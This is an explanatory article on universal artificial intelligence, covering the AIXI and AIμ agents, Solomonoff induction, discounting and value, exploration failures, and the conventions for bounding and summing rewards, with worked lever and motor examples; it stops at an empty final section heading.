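# Universal agents in general environments: AIXI and the conventions for encoding rewards

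## What do an agent and a general environment exchange?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of an agent that assumes almost nothing about its environment except that a computer program could generate it. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. The theory of such agents, universal artificial intelligence, belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. The theory drops most of the assumptions that make ordinary reinforcement learning tractable, so researchers call its setting general reinforcement learning.

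Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) set out the basic definitions. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), a series of papers followed, culminating in a book in 2005. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe the current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book because it explains the prerequisites more gently and adds twenty years of results.

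### The interaction cycle

Time runs in steps $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ At step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, made up of an observation and a reward. The observation can be any kind of data. The reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets and whose observations are camera and sensor data. Its reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

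Hutter modelled the agent and the environment as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write on tapes) joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private working tape. So far the two machines have symmetric roles, and either could be the agent. The reward, which Hutter then called "credit", breaks this symmetry because the environment supplies it. Hutter reasoned that people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

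Leike calls this a dualistic model because the agent and environment are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. This is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often false for an agent in the real world, which runs on hardware that is part of its environment. The theory still uses the model because it allows clean definitions.

A history is the sequence of everything exchanged so far, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$. We write $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$, or just $h$ where the step is clear.

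Some works, including *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023), start the sequence with a percept instead. In the latter, an agent always responds to a history that ends in a percept. The two orderings differ only in notation. Adding a dummy action with no effect to the front of a percept-first history makes it action-first, and adding a constant percept with reward 0 to the front of an action-first history makes it percept-first. In the percept-first ordering, the first reward arrives before the agent has acted, so the reward that follows action $t$ has index $t+1$.

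### Policies and environments

A policy tells the agent what to do after every possible history. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each history, and a stochastic policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ to each action. The policy has to cover even those histories that it would itself never bring about, a convention that Alexander and colleagues spell out because it simplifies later definitions. (They also use "agent" for what most of this literature calls a policy, and keep "policy" for a rule that looks only at the latest observation.)

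An environment $\nu$ is the matching rule on the other side. For every history $h$ and next action $a$ it gives a probability $\nu(e \mid h a)$ for each percept $e$. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment. Once a policy and an environment are in place, the probability of any history follows by multiplication:

$$\nu^\pi(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

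The percept at step $k$ may depend on anything in the past, including the very first action. It may not depend on actions still to come. In the step-by-step form this needs no extra rule, since $\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$ has no slot for a later action. But authors often describe an environment all at once, by the probability $\nu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n})$ that it returns the percepts $e_1 \dots e_n$ when fed the actions $a_1 \dots a_n$, and there the restriction has to be explicit. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, state this "chronological condition" as a single equation:

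$$\sum_{e_n} \nu(e_{1:n} \,\|\, a_{1:n}) = \nu(e_{<n} \,\|\, a_{<n}).$$

Summing the probabilities over all values of the last percept must give a result that does not depend on the last action. Suppose a device displayed, at step 1, the button that the agent will press at step 2. The probability that it displays "left" would be 1 if $a_2$ is left and 0 if $a_2$ is right. The left side of the equation would therefore depend on $a_2$, but the right side cannot, so the device is not an environment in this sense.

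An environment specifies the probabilities of percepts given the agent's actions. The notation can mislead here, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) stresses that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. For example, it gives the probability of each percept if the agent presses left, but not the probability that the agent will press left.

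### Environments with states, and one without

Most work on reinforcement learning makes the stronger assumption that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action: $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \nu(e_t \mid o_{t-1} a_t)$. The observation can then be called a "state". As *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) notes, an agent in an MDP doesn't need to remember its history, because the latest observation contains all the relevant information.

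For example, an agent might control a motor with a temperature gauge that reads "cool" or "hot". The agent can run the motor fast or slow, and the motor starts cool.

| Last reading | Action | Reward | Next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| cool | fast | 1 | hot with probability 3/4, cool with probability 1/4 |
| cool | slow | 0.6 | cool |
| hot | fast | 0 | hot |
| hot | slow | 0.2 | cool |

This becomes a history-based environment when each history's last observation (or "cool" if the history is empty) determines which row applies. After the history *fast, (hot, 1), slow, (cool, 0.2)*, the action *fast* yields the percept (hot, 1) with probability 3/4, as it did at the start, because the last observation is "cool" and the rest of the history makes no difference.

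If the gauge is covered, the agent sees only rewards and cannot tell which of its two states the motor is in. The environment is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and its history-based description changes. If the agent has just run a cool motor fast and received 1, a second fast run yields a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. If it has just run the motor slow, a fast run is certain to yield 1. The agent can distinguish these cases from the history but not from the latest observation, which is now blank. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, test agents in grid mazes with the same difficulty. The agent perceives only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls, so many places look alike, and no observation distinguishes a tile that dispenses rewards from an empty one.

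Hidden states widen the class considerably, but POMDPs with finitely many states still do not cover every environment. One counterexample has two buttons, left and right, and no informative observations. The reward is 1 at every step at which the agent has pressed left and right equally often so far, and 0 at all other steps. A program of a few lines can implement this environment, but no POMDP with finitely many states can. Suppose a POMDP with $n$ states did, and let $S_i$ be the set of states it could be in after $i$ presses of left. From every state in $S_i$, $i$ presses of right must end with reward 1. If a state also belonged to $S_j$ for some $j \neq i$, the same $i$ presses of right would have to end with reward 0. So the sets $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_{n+1}$ cannot overlap. Each contains at least one state, so the POMDP has at least $n+1$ states, which contradicts the assumption that it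 has $n$.

The program can do this because its counter has no upper limit. Allowing infinitely many states removes the difficulty, because the histories themselves can then serve as states. Leike points out that every environment becomes a POMDP in this way, and Hutter had used the same device in 2000 to match the framework with standard decision theory. The match is formally exact but of little practical help. As Hutter put it, "Every moment in the universe is unique!" A history only ever grows, so the agent never returns to a state.

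Any physical version of the button environment's counter would eventually overflow, and the real world may well have only finitely many states, but there would be far too many of them for that to be useful. Hutter had in mind an agent that exchanges messages of about $2^{16}$ bits, such as camera images, over a lifetime of at most $2^{32}$ steps. There are some $2^{65536}$ possible messages, so the agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. Leike has another reason to distrust Markov models. A learning agent's actions depend on its whole history, so learners are not Markov, and an agent confined to MDPs has to be more powerful than its environment. An environment that contains another learner therefore needs the general definition.

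States do not recur in a general environment, so an agent cannot use the usual method of learning an MDP, which is to visit each state many times, try each action there, and count what happens. A general environment also never resets, whereas many practical problems come in independent episodes, such as a series of chess games. Hutter showed that the best action in such problems depends only on the current episode, so losing one game does not affect the agent's prospects in the next.

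In a general environment, an agent may also be unable to recover from its mistakes. Theorems about MDPs often assume that the process is ergodic, which means that under any policy the agent gets from every state to every other in finite expected time. A weaker assumption, "weakly communicating", requires only that for each pair of states some policy does this. A general environment may satisfy neither assumption and can contain traps. The motor example would have a trap if running the motor fast while it was hot burned it out and made every later reward 0. An agent that knew the rules could easily avoid this, but one that had to learn them by trial could find out about the burnout only by causing it.

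### Discounting and value

The sum of all future rewards may be infinite, and then it cannot rank policies. The standard remedy is a discount function, which gives step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ such that all the weights together have a finite sum. The weight that remains from step $t$ onwards is

$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k.$$

The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. The same scheme covers an agent with a finite lifetime $m$ if $\gamma_t$ is 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards.

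The effective horizon measures how far ahead the agent looks under a given choice of weights. It is the number of steps after which only a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 459 steps, however old the agent is. With $\gamma_t = 1/t^2$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it is roughly $99t$, so the agent looks about a thousand steps ahead at step 10 and about a hundred thousand ahead at step 1,000.

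The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come, divided by the remaining weight:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right].$$

The division keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value does too. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same definition for geometric discounting, where dividing by the remaining weight amounts to multiplying the sum $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ by $1-\gamma$. Alexander and colleagues instead add up raw rewards and admit only environments in which the expected total stays within fixed bounds for every agent, which leaves any discounting to the environment.

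The formula requires $\nu$ to be a proper probability measure, so that the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 1 after every history and action. An environment where they can add up to less, as in AIXI's model of the world, needs a further convention.

One can also compute value step by step. The value after an action is the expected weighted sum, over the possible percepts, of the reward just received and the value of the resulting history. The weights are $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ for the reward and $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ for the value of the history. This is the Bellman equation of ordinary reinforcement learning, with histories in place of states.

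### AIμ: the agent that knows its environment

AIμ is the agent that knows the true environment $\mu$ and follows a policy whose value in $\mu$ is the highest possible after every history. Such a policy exists whenever rewards are bounded, the weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. If several actions tie for the best, AIμ can take any of them. Hutter claimed no novelty for AIμ and called it the essence of sequential decision theory.

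For a lifetime that ends at step $m$, the optimal value is

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left( \sum_{k=t}^{m} \gamma_k r_k \right) \prod_{k=t}^{m} \mu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

This is the expectimax formula, which takes the maximum over the agent's moves and the average over the environment's moves, in the order the moves occur.

In this example, the motor's gauge is uncovered, there is no burnout rule, and the lifetime is two steps, so $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 1$ and $\Gamma_1 = 2$. The calculation starts with the last step. At step 2, if the gauge reads cool, *fast* gives a reward of 1 and *slow* gives 0.6, so AIμ chooses *fast*. If it reads hot, *fast* gives 0 and *slow* gives 0.2, so AIμ chooses *slow*. The motor's temperature afterwards does not matter because later steps have no weight.

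The motor is cool at step 1. Running it fast gives a reward of 1 immediately and an average of $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac34 \cdot 0.2 = 0.4$ at step 2, for a total of 1.4. Running it slow gives 0.6 immediately and always leaves the motor cool, so the agent can get 1 at step 2, for a total of 1.6. AIμ therefore runs the motor slow first and fast second, and its value is $1.6/2 = 0.8$.

An agent that maximised only the next reward would have run fast and received a total of 1.4. In Hutter's example of chess with a reward only for winning, such an agent plays very badly. The best first action also depends on how the rewards are weighted. If step 2 counts $g$ times as much as step 1, *fast* is worth $1 + 0.4g$ and *slow* is worth $0.6 + g$, so AIμ runs fast first for any $g$ below 2/3.

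The order of maxima and sums also matters. A fast start is worth 1.4 only if the agent reads the gauge before it picks its second action. With the gauge covered, the agent must choose its second action without that information. A second fast run is then worth 0.25 on average and a slow one 0.3, so a fast start is worth 1.3, which makes the reading worth 0.1.

The same method works for any known environment and any finite lifetime, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of steps. Veness and colleagues give it as the number of possible action–percept pairs raised to the power of the number of steps. With 2 actions and 8 percepts, ten steps take about a trillion evaluations.

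The way the horizon moves can affect how much reward an agent collects. Hutter's definition in 2000 used no discount function. It allowed any rule for how far ahead to look, including a window that slides along with the agent, so that at every step it maximises the expected total of the next $m$ rewards. If the motor's operator has a sliding window of two steps, it runs the motor slow at step 1 and plans to run it fast at step 2. At step 2 the motor is still cool and the window again covers two steps, so the operator makes the same calculation and runs it slow again. It keeps postponing the fast run and collects 0.6 per step forever. Running fast when cool and slow when hot would have averaged 23/35, or about 0.66.

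Fixed weights rule out this kind of procrastination. The reward at step $k$ has weight $\gamma_k$ whenever the agent plans, so an optimal plan stays optimal as the agent carries it out. For geometric discounting, the Bellman equation gives the policy "fast when cool, slow when hot" a value of $(1 + 0.15\gamma)/(1 + 0.75\gamma)$ from a cool start. This value exceeds 0.6 for every $\gamma$ below 1, so AIμ runs the cool motor fast however little it discounts future rewards.

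Hutter also defined AIμ for an agent that doesn't know which deterministic environment it faces, so the probabilities in $\mu$ can describe uncertainty as well as chance. The agent assigns a probability to each candidate environment and, after every percept, discards the candidates that would have produced a different percept. Suppose three quarters of a factory's motors always overheat on the first fast run and the rest never do. A fast start then has an expected total reward of $\tfrac34 (1 + 0.2) + \tfrac14 (1 + 1) = 1.4$ over two steps, the same as before. Hutter proved that the agent always takes the same actions whether the probabilities describe chance or uncertainty about a deterministic environment. AIXI builds on this equivalence by treating the true environment as one unknown candidate among all those that a program could generate, and giving each a weight.

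## How does AIXI choose actions in an unknown environment?

AIXI makes the same calculation as AIμ, but it replaces the true environment $\mu$ with a weighted mixture of candidate environments, written $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi). Hutter first wrote the agent's name as AIξ, and "AIXI" spells out the Greek letter.

The mixture extends a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff began publishing in 1960. Solomonoff's predictor observes a sequence but cannot influence it, so it is easier to explain first.

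### Weighting programs by their length

A universal Turing machine $U$ is a machine that can run every program. Choosing $U$ amounts to choosing a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here $p$ is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there are too few short programs to produce more than a tiny share of such records. Using another universal machine would change $K$ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run the other's programs.

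The theory uses machines for which no program is the beginning of another. If fair coin flips supply the bits, they produce the program $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability. No sequence of flips can begin with two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, justify these weights by indifference, meaning that an agent with no information should treat both values of the next bit of a code as equally likely. In their example, a box contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. One code uses its first bit to separate vegetables from fruit and a second bit to separate apples from oranges. Under this code, the carrot has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. A code that gives each object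 its own letter makes all three equally likely. Indifference therefore determines the probabilities only once a code is chosen, and for AIXI the choice of $U$ plays that role.

### Predicting a sequence

Solomonoff's predictor assigns to each string $x$ the probability that $U$ prints something starting with $x$ when coin flips supply its program:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

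The star means that any continuation may follow $x$. The machine prints from left to right, never erases, and may run forever. The sum includes only minimal programs, which end at the last bit that $U$ reads before it finishes printing $x$. After seeing $x$, the predictor gives the next symbol $b$ the probability $M(xb)/M(x)$. Short programs dominate the sum, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight.

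The predictor learns any computable sequence quickly. If a program of 1,000 bits prints the sequence, that program alone ensures that $M$ assigns every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. This probability is at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor assigned to each symbol in turn. The product shrinks by at least half whenever the predictor assigns the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence runs.

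Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences that involve chance. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states it for sequences of bits drawn from any computable probability distribution $\mu$. At each step, $M$ and $\mu$ each give a probability that the next bit is 0. The expected sum of the squared differences between these probabilities, over all steps, is at most $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, plus a constant that depends only on $U$. An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the squares shrink to zero, so $M$'s probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

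### From sequences to environments

For an agent, each hypothesis has to be an environment that responds to actions. The universal mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

where $e_{1:t}$ are the percepts up to step $t$, $a_{1:t}$ are the actions, and $\nu$ runs over all lower semicomputable environments. An environment is lower semicomputable if some program can approximate each of its probabilities from below. As *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it formally, a function $f$ has this property if there is a computable function $\phi(x,k)$ that never decreases as $k$ grows and converges to $f(x)$. At no point does the program have to reveal how close it is. Every computable environment belongs to this class.

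An environment is an infinite table of probabilities, so its complexity needs its own definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* numbers all the machines that generate such environments and defines $K(\nu)$ as the complexity of $\nu$'s number. Because many machines can generate the same environment, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds up the weights of all of them. Under either definition, every environment has a positive weight, and those with short descriptions have the largest weights.

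There is another way to write the mixture, as a sum over deterministic programs $q$ that read the actions and print the percepts:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t}) = e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Hutter showed in 2000 that the two sums agree up to a constant factor. Deterministic programs can represent random environments because a program's text can include the outcomes of coin flips. An environment that uses ten coin flips corresponds to 1,024 programs, each ten bits longer than the program without the flips, so their combined weight exactly equals the weight of that one program.

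As percepts arrive, the weights change by Bayes' rule. The weight of $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$ is

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

In other words, each percept multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability which that environment gave to the percept, and the division makes the weights add up to 1 again. A deterministic environment that would have produced a different percept drops to weight zero and never recovers. The agent's own actions are not evidence, because environments assign no probabilities to actions. The mixture's prediction for the next percept is the average of all the environments' predictions under the current weights:

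$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t).$$

### The AIXI formula

AIXI puts $\xi$ where AIμ has $\mu$ in the expectimax formula. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter writes the result in one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_t + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

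The rightmost sum is the total weight of the programs $q$ that print exactly the percepts $e_1 \dots e_m$ when given the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$. The first $t-1$ actions and percepts have already happened, so only programs that reproduce all the past percepts contribute. The bracket contains the future rewards. The maxima and sums alternate as they do for AIμ, and $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest result.

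The formula leaves out the division by $\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$, which is the same for every action and so cannot affect the choice. With discounting, $\gamma_k r_k$ replaces $r_k$. Apart from the discount weights or lifetime, and the sets of actions and percepts, the only free choice is $U$. Hutter regarded the dependence on $U$ as slight, since another machine changes each weight by at most a constant factor, but an interpreter of 100 bits allows that factor to be as large as $2^{100}$.

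### An example with two levers

Suppose AIXI can pull a left or a right lever, two steps remain, and only two environments still fit the history. In environment 1, which has weight 1/4, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In environment 2, which has weight 1/8, the rewards are swapped. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3/8, gives beliefs of 2/3 in environment 1 and 1/3 in environment 2.

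If AIXI pulls left first, it receives 1 with probability 2/3. Whatever it receives, it then knows which environment it is in and can collect 1 at the last step, so the expected total is $2/3 + 1 = 5/3$. If it pulls right first, it learns just as much but receives 1 with probability only 1/3. The expected total is then $1/3 + 1 = 4/3$, so AIXI pulls left.

With the original weights, as in the one-line formula, the value of left is $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac18 \cdot 1 = 5/8$ and the value of right is $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac18 \cdot 2 = 4/8$. Both are 3/8 of the earlier values, so the choice is the same. An agent that could not learn from the first reward would pull left twice and expect $2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3$, which is 1/3 less than an agent that can change levers after the first reward.

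Noise slows learning because a single pull can't rule out an environment. Suppose the good lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and the bad lever with probability 1/4. If the left lever gives a reward, the weights become $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34$ and $\tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac14$, and the belief in environment 1 rises from 2/3 to 6/7. If it doesn't, this belief falls to 2/5, and AIXI pulls right at the last step.

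### Programs that stop responding

Some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing percepts. Hutter notes that a program may print a string and then halt, or keep running without printing anything more. Including only programs that never stop producing percepts would avoid the problem, but no algorithm can determine which programs these are.

To see why, suppose that some algorithm could list all the programs that print bits forever, and no others. One could then write a new program whose first bit is the opposite of the first program's first bit, whose second is the opposite of the second program's second, and so on. The new program would also print bits forever, but its output would differ from that of every program on the list, so the list could not be complete.

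Listing all programs, by contrast, is easy. The universal mixture therefore includes the ones that fall silent, and the price is that its probabilities can add up to less than 1. An assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. The chronological condition on environments weakens accordingly, from an equation to an inequality:

$$\sum_{e_t} \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \le \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}).$$

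The left side may now depend on the last action, because a program can fall silent after one action and carry on after another.

The probability missing at a single step is the measure loss. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define it as

$$L_\nu(h_{<t} a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t).$$

For example, a small program might always return a reward of 1 when the agent pulls left. When the agent pulls right, the program reads a random bit, then returns a reward of 0 if the bit is 0 and loops forever if the bit is 1.

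| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Measure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The mixture's measure loss is the average of the environments' losses under the current weights. If AIXI gives this program a weight of 1/4 and an otherwise identical program that always returns reward 0 after a right pull a weight of 3/4, the mixture's loss after a right pull is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1/8$.

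Solomonoff normalisation removes the loss by rescaling the probabilities at every step so that they add up to 1, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable. The standard definition of AIXI keeps the loss. Martin and colleagues interpret the lost probability as the agent's probability of dying, while Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next.

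### What AIXI learns, and what it may never learn

The convergence result for Solomonoff's predictor also holds when an agent acts on an environment. If the true environment $\mu$ is computable and never stops sending percepts, $\xi$'s predictions of the next percept converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, along the history that the agent's actions produce. The proof hardly changes, because the probabilities are only conditioned on the actions.

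Correct predictions lead to correct values. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* contains a proof that for every policy $\pi$ and every such environment $\mu$,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

with probability 1 when $\pi$ interacts with $\mu$. This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter had earlier proved a weaker version, in which the difference vanishes only on average. Since the theorem holds for every policy, it holds for AIXI's own, so AIXI eventually knows how much reward its way of acting will bring.

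AIXI may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. It has no separate rule for exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes exploration in AIXI as a by-product of planning. The chance of gaining useful information raises an action's expected reward, and AIXI takes the action if that makes it the best one available. In the lever example, both first pulls were equally informative, so AIXI could explore without sacrificing any reward. When exploring does require a sacrifice, AIXI may choose not to explore.

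Suppose that the left lever always pays 1/2. In a stingy environment, with weight 1/4, the right lever always pays 0. In a generous one, with weight 1/64, it always pays 1. The belief in the generous environment is then 1/17. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling left forever has a value of 0.5. Trying the right lever once and then keeping to the better lever has a value of

$$0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{17} + 0.9 \left(\tfrac{1}{17} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{16}{17} \cdot \tfrac12 \right) \approx 0.482.$$

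AIXI therefore pulls left and receives 1/2, as it would in either environment. Its beliefs don't change, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If the true environment is the generous one, AIXI perfectly predicts what it will observe and correctly estimates the value of its own policy, but it forgoes half of the available reward forever. With a more patient discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, trying the right lever is worth about 0.525, so AIXI pulls it at the first step and learns which environment it is in.

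The convergence results also depend on the true environment being computable. Leike considers this a safe assumption for the physical world because the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a system with finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information.

AIXI is incomputable because no program can evaluate $\xi$ exactly. Its degree of incomputability depends partly on how one values histories in which the percepts stop. Genewein and colleagues point out that being incomputable places AIXI outside the class of environments it considers. An environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not computable either, so the guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict its percepts does not apply there.

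## Which conventions turn rewards into numbers, and when are they harmless?

AIμ and AIXI both maximise a sum of numerical rewards. The literature contains several conventions for which numbers an environment may use and how to add them up. Most are meant to ensure that every policy has a value and that some policy has the highest value.

### Finite sets and a bounded range

In 2003 Hutter assumed finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and some maximum, and a finite lifetime for the agent. Having finitely many actions guarantees that there is a best one. If an agent could choose among levers numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lever $n$ gave a reward of $1 - 1/n$, there would always be a better lever. Having finitely many percepts makes each expected reward a finite sum. It also allows only finitely many different rewards, so they are bounded anyway and the assumed range only fixes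 their scale.

The finite lifetime keeps total reward finite. Most later work instead uses discount weights with a finite sum, and then the bound on rewards matters. Suppose rewards were unbounded, and a button gave a reward of $3^k$ if the agent first pressed it at step $k$, and nothing afterwards. With weights $\gamma_k = 2^{-k}$, the discounted reward is $(3/2)^k$. Waiting one more step always raises this by half, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. Bounded rewards rule this out because the weights eventually shrink any reward to almost nothing.

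Rewards are usually bounded between 0 and 1, which keeps normalised values in the same range. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this range to limit how much the distant future can matter. If two policies act alike for the first $k$ steps, their values at the start differ by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$ in any environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values of two policies that agree for 459 steps differ by at most 0.01. If rewards ranged from −1 to 1, the limit would be 0.02.

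Some results require rewards that are never negative, including Hutter's for a time-bounded version of AIXI and Leike and Hutter's on the computability of values. This requirement helps because programs can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's mixture only from below. If no reward is negative, raising the estimate of a probability can only raise the estimate of the expected reward, so a program can approximate the expected reward from below too. A negative reward could make that estimate fall instead.

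*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards from −1 to 1, so an environment can punish as well as reward. It also requires the set of rewards to contain $-r$ whenever it contains $r$.

### Rational rewards

Alexander and Hutter build on an existing measure of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines it as an agent's performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Both papers use only rational rewards. A program can write a rational number exactly, as a pair of whole numbers, and can check whether two are equal, but no program can do this check for all computable real numbers. Alexander and Hutter also make the probabilities rational so that they can encode each distribution over percepts as a finite bit string.

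If values are normalised, using rational rewards has almost no effect. Rounding every reward to the nearest thousandth when computing values changes no policy's value by more than 0.0005, so a policy that is optimal for the rounded rewards falls short of the true optimum by at most 0.001. If rewards are summed without discounting, however, small errors can accumulate. An environment that gives a reward of 0.0004 at each of 2,500 steps gives 1 in total, but rounding to thousandths would reduce this to 0.

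The coarsest choice, and the one Hutter had in mind for a universal agent, is to allow only the rewards 0 and 1. An environment can still give an average reward of 0.6 by giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.6. The agent then learns less from each reward, so it needs many to tell an average of 0.6 from 0.5.

### Adding rewards up

Suppose an environment gives a reward of $(-1)^n$ after the agent's $n$th action, whatever the action is. The total reward alternates between −1 and 0 and never converges, so if value is the undiscounted sum of all rewards, no policy has a value in this environment. Alexander and Hutter give this example to show how punishments (negative rewards) complicate the theory. Without them, the total never falls, so it either converges or grows without limit.

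Discounting solves the problem. With geometric weights, the sum is $-\gamma + \gamma^2 - \gamma^3 + \dots = -\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is about −0.47 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Dividing by the total weight of 9 gives a value of about −0.053.

Another solution is to use the average reward per step, which tends to 0 in this example but can fail to exist in other environments. If an environment pays 1 at step 1, 0 at the next two steps, 1 at the next four, 0 at the next eight, and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. An average over an infinite future also ignores any finite stretch of it, so an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering its score.

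*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) compares the average reward over ever longer lifetimes with the discounted value at ever later steps, and shows that the two limits are equal if both exist. For the alternating rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$, only the average has a limit, because the discounted value flips between −0.053 and 0.053 forever. With weights $1/t^2$, the discounted value tends to 0, as the average does. Hutter also showed that if the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, as it does here, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does.

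Dividing by the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ keeps values comparable over time. If the reward is always 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the normalised value is 1 at every step, but the undivided value falls to about 0.00027 by step 100. All policies share the same $\Gamma_t$ at a given step, so the division never changes which policy is better. It does affect what some theorems mean. For example, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. Without the division, this result would be trivial, because both numbers would shrink to 0 whatever AIXI believed. Wyeth and Hutter leave out the division in a paper mainly about replacing the discounted sum with other measures of how good a history is.

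### Limiting the total instead of discounting

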